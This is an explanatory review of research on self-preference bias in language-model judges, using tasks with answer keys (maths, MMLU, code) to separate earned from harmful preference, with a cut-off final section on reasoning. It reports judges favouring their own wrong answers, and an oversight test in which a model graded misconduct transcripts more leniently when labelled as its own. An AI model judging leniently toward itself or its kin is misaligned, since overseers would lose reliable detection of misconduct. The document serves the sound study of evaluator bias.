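# Telling legitimate from harmful self-preference in AI judges with tasks that have objective answers

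## What self-preference is, and why an answer key is needed to judge it

Developers and researchers use language models to do much of the grading of other language models. The grading model, called the judge, receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict on their quality. The model that wrote an answer is called its generator. One model often fills both roles, since a strong model is a natural choice for either. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers over those of other models. This is difficult to study because the judge's own answers may really be better.

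In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" only to mean that the judge and generator are the same underlying model under different prompts, with no psychological meaning. A judge can favour its own text without recognising it. Some studies extend the term to a whole model family, meaning models from one developer's line. For example, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that never see their own outputs, only those of other models in their family.

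### How a model acts as a judge

The practice took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' replies to open-ended questions. No program could check such replies, and human graders were slow and expensive. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

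In pairwise comparison, one of several judging formats, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The verdict can be a single token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a model produces at each step. Some experimenters ask for "A", "B" or "T" and take the label to which the model gives the highest probability. Others keep the probabilities themselves, such as 0.7 for A.

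In scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, say from one to five. Ranking many models this way takes fewer judgments than comparing their answers in pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and sixty make 1,770. But scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when the judge changes.

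The third format is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, usually called a rubric, with items such as "the reply contains no commas". Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe its growing use in benchmarks and in training. A checklist needs neither a rival answer nor a numerical scale. But Pombal and colleagues point out that a judge may mark its own work generously because it is lenient with every model, so detecting self-preference requires comparing its marks for itself with its marks for unrelated models.

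In pairwise comparison, verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges each pair of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 picked the first answer in 75% of cases. This was a hard test, as even people could not always tell the answers apart. But Panickssery and colleagues, who compared news summaries from different writers, also saw preferences reverse with the order: 25% of the time for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports order sensitivity in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

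If a judge's own answer came first more often than not, a preference for the first answer would look like self-preference. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the most common remedy is to swap positions, so that the judge sees each pair in both orders. Experimenters then merge the two verdicts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues award a win only to an answer that wins in both orders. In the later *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also let a win stand if the other order gave a tie, and they record a tie when the two orders produce opposite winners. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. The merging rule can matter a good deal. Under either of the first two, a judge that always picks the first answer gets only ties, so it shows no self-preference even though its verdicts are worthless.

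Such judges decide rankings on benchmarks like MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Developers also use their own models to grade those same models alongside competitors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test of even-handedness graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check the results, the company re-ran 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader.

A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward signal that a model is trained to increase. If the judge is the model being trained, or a closely related one, self-preference can reinforce itself, because the model learns to produce what it already favours, whether or not its work improves.

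AI judges are also used for oversight, where they read records of a model's behaviour and look for misconduct. A judge that was lenient towards models like itself would miss some of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test for this leniency. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and the testers told it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 showed a small but clear effect, grading transcripts more leniently by 0.1 points out of 10 when they were labelled as Claude's.

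### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues were among the first to look for self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared the win rates that AI judges gave models with those that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had so little data, they declined to say whether the bias was real. They added that a cleaner experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

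Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and then judge the summaries in pairs. They had no human ratings to compare with, but adding up the shares that models awarded themselves partly made up for this. Suppose two models judge the same pairs, each pair holding one summary by each model. If both judged every summary fairly, the share the first awards itself and the share the second awards itself would add up to 1. For every pair of models, the sum was more than 1. So if there is a single fact about which summary is better, at least one of the two gave itself too large a share. We can't determine from the sum which model did so, or on which articles.

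The same study proposed that models favour their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. Across models trained to different degrees, self-preference rose linearly with this ability, which the study calls self-recognition. The study treats this correlation as evidence for its explanation but acknowledges that it is not proof.

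Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation, namely that judges favour text that is familiar to them. Their measure of familiarity is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a given model. A language model assigns a probability to each token in the light of the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

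A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 on that text. If it gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Text a model wrote tends to have low perplexity for that model, largely because the model generates text by choosing tokens it considers likely.

Using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots, Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity replies, which are those a model finds more predictable. Several judges did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. If this is right, self-preference is a by-product of a preference for familiar text. GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference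 of the eight models in the study, but its perplexities were not available, so the researchers could not test this explanation on it. As a partial substitute, they added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to the test and found the same preference for low perplexity.

### The quality confound

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answer, but this doesn't separate bias from cases where the judge's answer is actually better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model competing against a much weaker one might be right to choose itself every time.

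Subtracting the share of wins that the judge deserves does not work either, at least not by itself. Suppose a model writes the better answer to 80 questions out of 100 and, as a judge, also chooses its own answer 80 times. Here are three judges that fit this description.

| Judge | Chooses itself when its answer is better (80 questions) | Chooses itself when its answer is worse (20 questions) | Total |
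|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Judge A makes no mistakes. Judge B chooses its own answer four times in five regardless of what the answers are like, so its verdicts carry no information about quality. Judge C always chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, but rejects it in a quarter of the cases where it is better. All three have a self-preference rate equal to their true win rate, so subtracting one from the other gives zero for each.

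Roytburg and colleagues write out the algebra behind this. Let w be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better. Let m be the rate at which it chooses itself on those questions, and u the rate at which it chooses itself on the rest. Then

self-preference rate − w = (1 − w) · u − w · (1 − m).

They call the first term on the right "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". For judge C, the terms are 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25, which both equal 0.2 and cancel. Only u is relevant to whether a judge favors its own bad work, and u cannot be determined from the headline rate.

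Something close to this occurs in real data. Wataoka and colleagues give counts for 2,238 pairs in which GPT-4 judged its own reply against a rival's. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the pairs and GPT-4 preferred it in 90%, which looks like near-perfect calibration. But people preferred the rival's reply in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose its own in 160 of those (58%). Their measure detects this. It takes the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with people who favoured its reply (94.5%) and subtracts the rate at which it agreed with people who favoured the rival's (42.5%), which gives 0.52.

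Those 160 verdicts may not have been mistakes. One example in the paper suggests that agreement with human votes is a doubtful standard. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then listed ten things, while GPT-3.5 went straight to its list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply and GPT-4 preferred its own, but neither reply was wrong. On questions like this, human votes reflect taste, and having a different taste does not by itself make a judge biased. We can call a verdict mistaken only on a task where something other than taste decides which answer is better.

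### What an answer key settles

An answer key is whatever settles correctness without a judge's opinion. Chen and colleagues, who ran the first large experiment of this kind, used three sorts:

- For mathematics, the model writes out a solution, and a program compares its final answer with a reference answer. The problems come from MATH500, a set of 500.
- For factual knowledge, the questions are multiple-choice, from a broad test named MMLU, and the program checks the chosen option against the correct one.
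- For code, the program runs what the model wrote against unit tests, which feed it inputs and check that the outputs are right. The tasks come from a benchmark named MBPP+.

The judge does not see the answer key. It gets only the question and the two responses, including their working, and chooses between them as it would in any other comparison. Answer keys contain errors, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, but grading against a key does not depend on who wrote the response.

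Once the key has marked both responses, every pair falls into one of four cases.

| Judge's own response | Rival's response | What it means if the judge prefers its own | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Legitimate self-preference | Kept |
| Wrong | Right | Harmful self-preference | Kept |
| Right | Right | Unclear: style, clarity or bias | Set aside |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unclear: no correct choice exists | Set aside |

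When a judge favours its own response, the self-preference is legitimate if that response is the better one by the answer key and harmful if it is the worse one. Either kind can occur only in mixed pairs, where exactly one response is correct.

Chen and colleagues measure a judge's accuracy without the pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong. If both are right, the judge can only choose on grounds such as style, which the answer key doesn't cover. If both are wrong, one may contain a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense. A sensible judge would prefer the one with the slip, but both count as wrong under the key. Bias may well affect the judge's choices in these pairs, and it might even be strongest there because there is no difference in correctness to limit it, but the key can't be used to distinguish bias from reasonable taste.

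The main quantity of interest is the harmful rate, which is the share of mixed pairs where the judge prefers its own response, counting only pairs where that response is wrong. If "better" in the earlier example means "right where the rival is wrong", the harmful rate is 0% for judge A, 80% for judge B and 100% for judge C, so the three judges no longer look alike. A tie in such a pair is also an error, but it does not count as self-preference.

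This precision requires a lot of data. Suppose that the judge answers 90% of questions correctly and its rival 80%, and that their errors are independent. Then both are right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 2%. Only the judge is right on 18%, and only the rival on 8%. Out of 500 problems, that leaves 40 pairs from which to estimate the harmful rate. In practice there would probably be fewer, because both models tend to fail on the same hard questions. A more capable judge also leaves fewer pairs to study because it makes fewer errors.

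The label "harmful" also describes an outcome, not its cause. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions by two other models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. In one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. None of those answers was its own, so a judge can evidently back a wrong answer without any self-preference. When the wrong answer happens to be the judge's own, the same kind of error is counted in the harmful rate.

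## Would the judge have chosen anyone's wrong answer?

The harmful rate counts only pairs from questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. A model that could not solve a problem will often struggle to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them, and some of its mistaken verdicts will favour its own response. Roytburg and colleagues raised this objection to the harmful rates that Chen and colleagues had measured and to three other studies of self-preference, and they devised a control for it.

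They split bias into unearned credit and unrecognized merit, and the objection concerns only unearned credit. The split isolates the harmful rate but doesn't show why it is high. The judge may favour its own text, or it may be unable to judge these questions.

### Judging a question after failing it

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *No Free Labels* that judges do worse on questions they cannot answer. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had trained analysts mark each response right or wrong. They then showed judges pairs with one right and one wrong response, and measured the judges' agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.28 on questions it had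 got wrong. The figures were 0.48 and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.60 and 0.22 for Phi-4. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, agreeing with the analysts little better than chance on both sets.

The same experiment hints at how judges go wrong. In one condition, Krumdick and colleagues included the judge's own answer to the question in its instructions as a reference to mark against. GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.78 on the questions it could answer and fell to 0.14 on those it could not. When the reference was a correct answer written by a person, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80. So a judge that marks responses against its own solution does well when that solution is right and very badly when it is wrong.

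### A judge that ignores authorship

A toy judge shows how much apparent self-preference this can produce. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. The judge answered 15 as the generator, and the rival answered 12. The judge then sees both responses without knowing who wrote them. It solves the problem again and votes for whichever response matches its new answer. If neither matches, it flips a coin.

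The new answer need not be the old one, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Let r be the probability that the judge repeats its error and answers 15 again, and t the probability that it now finds the truth. With the remaining probability, 1 − r − t, it arrives at some third answer and has to flip the coin. Then

harmful rate = r + (1 − r − t)/2 = 1/2 + (r − t)/2.

If a judge repeats its error 30% of the time and finds the correct answer 20% of the time, its harmful rate is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. If it repeats its error 80% of the time and finds the correct answer 10% of the time, the rate is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. An experimenter who saw only the 0.85 might well conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards its own work, even though its procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

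The formula gives more than 1/2 whenever the judge is more likely to repeat its error than to correct it. This will be common on the questions that are counted, because the judge has already failed each of them once, which is evidence that it tends to fail them. The same effect might make strong judges look worse than weak ones, because the few questions a strong model fails may be ones it reliably gets wrong, while a weak model fails many questions through slips it would not repeat.

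A reader commenting on an online summary of the study by Panickssery and colleagues described much the same mechanism. To mark an answer, the reader said, a judge implicitly has to answer the question and compare the results, and two runs of one model will agree more often than runs of two different models. The reader pointed out that a person who answered the same questions twice would also agree with themselves more often than with someone else.

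*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated an even simpler judge of this type. It marked a multiple-choice answer as correct if and only if it had chosen the same option. Such a judge would give itself full marks on any test. It also overrated most models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the errors they shared with it, and it underrated models more accurate than itself. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. The simulated judge read no text, so a preference for familiar wording could not have contributed to the overrating or underrating.

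Krumdick and colleagues report that judges were, on average, more likely to pass their own wrong responses than those of other models. We can't tell from this alone which explanation is right, because the toy judge would do the same. But the gap narrowed when the judges had a correct answer to mark against, as we would expect if much of it came from judges repeating their own errors.

### Proxy answers as a control

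Roytburg and colleagues' control keeps the question and the rival's correct response, but replaces the judge's wrong response with a different model's wrong response, called the proxy answer. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has a response of its own to prefer. If the judge votes for the proxy answer as often as it voted for its own, its original votes are not evidence of self-preference.

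They match proxies question by question. For each question that the judge failed and the rival got right, they look for other models that also failed it, and have the judge compare each of their responses with the rival's. A vote here is a probability. Suppose that the judge gives its own wrong response a probability of 0.8 against the rival's, and gives three proxy answers 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 against the same response. The proxies average 0.6, so the difference for this question is 0.2. In symbols,

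Δ(x) = s(own wrong response) − average of s(proxy answer),

where s is the probability of a vote for that response over the rival's on question x. The mean of Δ over all N questions is the excess self-preference, and the test statistic is

t = mean of Δ / √(variance of Δ / N).

This is a one-sided paired t-test. Each question serves as its own control, so a question on which the judge would vote for any wrong answer adds nothing to the mean. The null hypothesis is that the excess is zero or less, so only a positive excess can count as significant.

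Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 37,448 queries, with 16 models and nine datasets, including reading comprehension and open-ended tasks. For mathematics, factual questions and code, they repeated Chen and colleagues' design, with eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and seven rivals. The judge gave its verdict as a single token, without reasoning first, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the responses.

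### What remains on mathematics, facts and code

In the table, the figure before each arrow is the harmful rate in per cent, and the figure after it is the excess self-preference in percentage points. The number of examples is in brackets, and an asterisk marks an excess with p < 0.05. The sizes in the models' names are in billions of parameters, the values learned in training.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
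|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 → −5.1 (144) | 18.7 → −12.6 (210) | 28.0 → −0.3 (147) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 → −1.5 (71) | 53.9 → 2.8* (173) | 50.1 → −0.4 (107) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 9.4 (29) | 52.8 → 10.3* (111) | 45.0 → 6.6* (73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 → −4.7 (129) | 35.5 → 0.3 (145) | 29.6 → 1.0* (107) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 → −1.6 (106) | 33.9 → −5.9 (119) | 22.9 → 0.0 (104) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 → −2.8 (28) | 60.0 → 12.9* (70) | 25.8 → 6.9* (72) |
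| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 → 1.4 (99) | 43.2 → 0.9 (123) | 41.0 → 8.4* (65) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 → 12.4* (24) | 67.6 → 17.1* (66) | 15.3 → 0.5 (56) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 → −2.1 (73) | 46.8 → 7.3* (109) | 37.8 → 6.5* (83) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 (50) | 65.4 → 23.3* (58) | 38.7 → 9.0* (63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → 20.0* (20) | 62.0 → 19.3* (50) | 25.8 → 10.3* (45) |

The second figure in each cell is the difference between two rates, not a corrected harmful rate. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time. Its second figure is 20.0 points, which implies that it chose other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time.

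The weakest judges showed almost no excess. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest harmful rate on code, at 50.1%, but its excess was slightly below zero, so it chose the wrong program about half the time, whoever had written it. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B voted for other models' wrong answers about 31% of the time and for its own only 19%.

The large judges mostly keep a clear excess. Qwen2.5-72B shows an excess on all three benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B has the largest in the table, 23.3 points on MMLU. Size doesn't fully explain the excess, though, since neither 70B Llama model shows any on mathematics. The control also changes which judges look worst. On code, Qwen2.5-72B tied for the third-lowest harmful rate but has the highest excess.

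After the control, the average excess self-preference is about 7 points on MMLU, compared with 4 on MBPP+ and 2 on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues found the MMLU result surprising for a multiple-choice test. They suggest that models may have come to prefer particular styles of persuasion in the later stages of training.

A high harmful rate doesn't always come with a large excess. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong MATH500 solutions against correct ones by Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, it chose its own 99.6% of the time. The excess was only 4.9 points, so it must have chosen other models' wrong solutions over Mistral-7B's correct ones about 95% of the time too, perhaps because Mistral-7B's working was poor. Against Mistral-Small, the same judge chose its own wrong solutions only 21.2% of the time, but the excess was 16.8 points.

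These breakdowns use very few examples. Even the pooled MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 examples. Its p-value of 0.00037 implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the data are compatible with an excess anywhere from 10 to 30 points.

### The headline figure of 89.6%

Roytburg and colleagues summarize their results by stating that difficulty in judging accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The figure is an average of relative reductions. For each judge and dataset they compute

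relative reduction = (harmful rate − excess) / harmful rate.

The reduction equals the proxy rate divided by the harmful rate, because the excess is the harmful rate minus the rate of votes for proxy answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, it is 34.1/54.1, or 63%. A judge that flips a coin every time has a reduction of 100%. The reduction is above 100% if a judge votes for other models' wrong answers more often than its own, as Llama-3.2-3B does on MMLU, where its reduction is 167%.

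The paper's main results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Four concern news summaries, and the plain average over the other 50 is 89.5%, so the headline figure almost certainly comes from those 50. Sixteen of them are above 100%, but capping these at 100% would lower the average only to about 85%.

More importantly, the average gives a 3B judge the same weight as a 72B one. The reductions for Qwen2.5-72B are 63% on MATH500, 69% on MMLU and 60% on MBPP+, and Llama-3.3-70B's reduction on MMLU is 64%. People normally want a strong judge, and for these two roughly a third of the harmful rate remains. A large reduction also doesn't mean that the remaining bias is small. A judge that chose its own wrong answers 90% of the time and other models' 45% of the time would have a reduction of 50% but still an excess of 45 points.

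Roytburg and colleagues describe the figure differently in the lay summary on the conference's website, saying that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of "reported instances". Their results do not support that claim. The signature is that a judge does worse when one of the candidates is its own, and their test finds a significant excess in about half of the combinations.

The statements about significance are easier to reconcile. According to the abstract, 51% of initial findings remain significant, and according to the introduction, 50% lose significance. Both describe the same 54 combinations. By the listed p-values, 28 stay below 0.05 (52%) and 26 do not (48%), so both statements roughly match the data. The introduction also puts the share of experiments with no bias or negative bias at 44%, but the listed values give 21 of 54, or 39%.

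On the three benchmarks with answer keys, 16 of 33 combinations remain significant (two on MATH500, seven on MMLU and seven on MBPP+). If no judge had any excess, we would expect one or two by chance. Significance is a poor guide to the size of the excess here, because the number of examples varies so much. Llama-3.1-8B's excess of 1.0 point on code, from 107 examples, is significant, while Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on mathematics, from 29 examples, narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051). Losing significance is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased, particularly on MATH500.

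### How certain the votes were

Roytburg and colleagues also asked whether judges vote more confidently when one of the responses is their own. They measured uncertainty with binary entropy. For a judge that gives one response a probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when the judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47.

On questions they had failed, judges that were more uncertain when the pair included their own response also tended to be more uncertain when a proxy answer replaced it. The correlation between a judge's average entropy in the two cases was 0.85. The paper takes this as support for the view that the difficulty of the question, rather than authorship, drives the uncertainty. In 23 of 32 combinations of judge and benchmark for mathematics, facts and code, judges' votes were also somewhat less certain on questions they had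 failed than on questions they had answered correctly.

The entropy result fits the objection, but it would also fit strong self-preference. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, so it measures how sure a judge is but doesn't show which response it favours. A judge that gave its own wrong answers a probability of 0.9 and everyone else's 0.1 would be strongly biased, but its entropy would be 0.47 in both cases.

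### When the proxy makes a different mistake

The control assumes that a proxy answer differs from the judge's own only in who wrote it. But a question with one right answer can have many wrong ones, so a proxy answer that is also wrong may be wrong in a different way.

Consider the toy judge again. The correct answer is 12, the judge's earlier answer was 15, and the proxy answer is 18. The judge solves the problem afresh. If it repeats its error and gets 15, this matches neither of the responses in front of it, so it flips a coin. It votes for the rival if it finds the truth. Assume for simplicity that it never happens to make the proxy's mistake. Then it votes for the proxy answer with probability (1 − t)/2, and the excess is

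[r + (1 − r − t)/2] − (1 − t)/2 = r/2.

The excess measured by the control is therefore half the rate at which the judge repeats its own errors. The numbers for the two versions of the toy judge are below.

| | Repeats its error 30%, finds the truth 20% | Repeats its error 80%, finds the truth 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own wrong answer | 55% | 85% |
| Votes for a proxy with the same wrong answer | 55% | 85% |
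| Votes for a proxy with a different wrong answer | 40% | 45% |
| Excess when the wrong answers differ | 15 points | 40 points |

If the proxy makes the same mistake as the judge, the control works and the excess is zero. If it makes a different mistake, the judge that usually repeats its own errors shows an excess of 40 points, twice that of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, even though it ignores authorship. If strong models repeat their errors more than weak ones, this artefact will be largest for the judges that still show an excess in the reanalysis.

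How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured this for 71 models on 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

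If a share a of the proxies make the judge's own mistake, the toy judge's excess becomes (1 − a) · r/2. For a judge that repeats its errors 80% of the time, the excess is 23 points when a is 42%, 16 points at 60% and 5 points at 87%. The three highest excesses on MMLU in the reanalysis are between 17 and 23 points. We don't know how often those judges repeat their errors, so we can't say that the artefact explains these excesses, but it is plausibly large enough to account for much of them.

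It may operate more on MMLU than on mathematics, because the judges in these tests gave a verdict at once, without writing any working. A model may well recall the answer to a factual question that way, but it is unlikely to solve a competition problem from scratch. If so, the toy judge describes MMLU, where the excess is highest on average, better than it describes MATH500.

Proxies can also differ in quality. Weak models fail more questions than strong ones, so a strong judge's proxies will tend to include many from weaker models, whose wrong solutions may be visibly worse than its own. A 72B model that prefers its own careful but mistaken solution to a muddled one may be recognizing better work. Some of a small judge's proxies come from stronger models and may be better than its own wrong answers, which might explain why Llama-3.2-3B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

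### How well the checks answer this

Roytburg and colleagues foresaw several of these problems. They compared each judge's overall win rate against its rivals with the win rate of its proxies, weighted by how many answers each proxy supplied. The two rates correlated at 0.85 and were nearly equal, which suggests that the question-by-question matching selects proxies of roughly similar ability to the judge. They also found that the average excess stayed about the same as the number of proxies per question rose. This eases the concern about noise, but adding more proxies with different mistakes would not remove the artefact.

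Another check excludes proxies from the judge's own family. If judges favour their whole family, a possibility *Who Judges Matters* investigates, using family members as controls would make the excess come out too low. Excluding them raised the average excess only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. But this average includes the many judges with no excess, so it could hide a larger change in a few of them. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same developer share more of their mistakes, so a small rise could come from the remaining proxies' answers matching the judge's less closely as easily as from favouritism towards the family.

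The two most relevant checks restrict the proxies further. One keeps only proxies that gave the same final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differs. The other keeps only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The paper reports both as averages over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. The results appear below in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, for the seven judges whose excess is positive in at least one column. The excess is negative in every column for the other four.

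| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 (1.5) | −3.1 (1.9) | −3.9 (2.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 (1.9) | −0.1 (2.5) | 2.7 (3.8) |
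| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

The column for all proxies does not match the main results. Qwen2.5-7B's three excesses average 8.8 points in the main results, but this column gives 0.5. For Gemma-2-27B, the two figures are 3.6 and −6.8. The data may have been pooled differently for this analysis, so it seems safest to compare columns only within this table.

The same-answer check addresses the problem of different mistakes by using cases where the proxy has the same wrong answer as the judge. In these cases the toy judge's excess is zero, but Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B still have excesses of 8 to 13 points, each at least three standard errors above zero. So something besides matching final answers leads these three judges to prefer their own wrong responses. Qwen2.5-72B's excess drops by more than a third, as we would expect if different mistakes had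 produced part of it. The other eight judges have no excess left that would count as self-preference.

The check is harder to interpret for code. A multiple-choice answer is a letter and a mathematics answer is usually a number, but two faulty programs can fail the same tests for unrelated reasons.

Even when the final answers are identical, the working differs, and the strong judge's may be more convincing. The accuracy check deals with this better, and much less of the excess remains. With the two closest models as proxies, the excesses of Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are within about one standard error of zero. Qwen2.5-72B still has an excess of 7.9 points, about two standard errors from zero. These estimates are too noisy to rule out a real effect of several points in all three models.

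Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold however they choose proxies, with only two judges changing sign. But in their table, three judges change sign under each restriction, and the size of the excess in the strongest judges depends heavily on how the proxies are chosen. The paper also applies the two restrictions separately, so a proxy of similar ability can still make a different mistake, and a proxy with the same wrong answer can still be a much weaker model. Applying both would better test whether the largest judges favour their own work, but it would need far more questions that those judges get wrong than the 20 that MATH500 supplied for Qwen2.5-72B.

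## Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The judges in the main proxy test gave their verdicts in a single token, so they could not work through the question again first. An obvious remedy is to have the judge reason before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the harmful rate, Roytburg and colleagues found an inconsistent benefit, and Pombal and colleagues found none. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measures something different.

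### Short and long chains of reasoning

Chen and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the judge outputs only a label. In the second, the same model writes a step-by-step argument, or chain of thought, before its verdict. In the third, the judge is a "distilled" reasoning model, a Llama or Qwen model trained further to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

The table gives the harmful rate in per cent for the three conditions in that order.

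| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 → 22.8 → 15.3 | 48.1 → 41.2 → 40.2 | 65.4 → 21.1 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 → 21.2 → 17.6 | 73.4 → 68.5 → 61.9 | 44.1 → 34.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 19.3 → 17.0 | 63.6 → 40.4 → 33.1 | 47.7 → 32.7 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 → 27.0 → 24.0 | 68.4 → 63.3 → 53.1 | 53.6 → 41.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 → 56.2 → 34.6 | 76.0 → 57.1 → 55.9 | 50.2 → 30.1 → 5.4 |

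The rate falls at every step. The short chains averaged between 97 and 520 tokens, depending on the judge and the task. The long chains averaged 410 to 510 tokens on MMLU, 796 to 1,473 on mathematics and 1,222 to 1,516 on code.

The number of tokens a judge writes doesn't reliably predict how much reasoning helps. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 97 tokens on average and its rate fell by 38 points, while Qwen2.5-32B wrote 126 and its rate fell by 15. The task seems to matter more. For the 32B models, going from 130 to 496 tokens on MMLU lowered the rate by only about one point, but going from 520 to 1,516 on code lowered it by 25. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more on tasks that require it. This makes sense, since a judge can check a program by tracing it line by line, but reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know.

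Some of these averages depend on very few pairs, because each of the seven rivals counts equally regardless of how many pairs it supplies. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answers to Mistral-7B's correct ones 100% of the time in the first two conditions, and so did its distilled counterpart in the third. Against GPT-4o, the rates in the three conditions were 33.3%, 11.1% and 0%.

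### What else changes in the third condition

The first and second conditions use the same model, answers and pairs. In the third, the distilled models judge their own answers, so the judge, the answers and the set of failed questions change along with the length of the reasoning.

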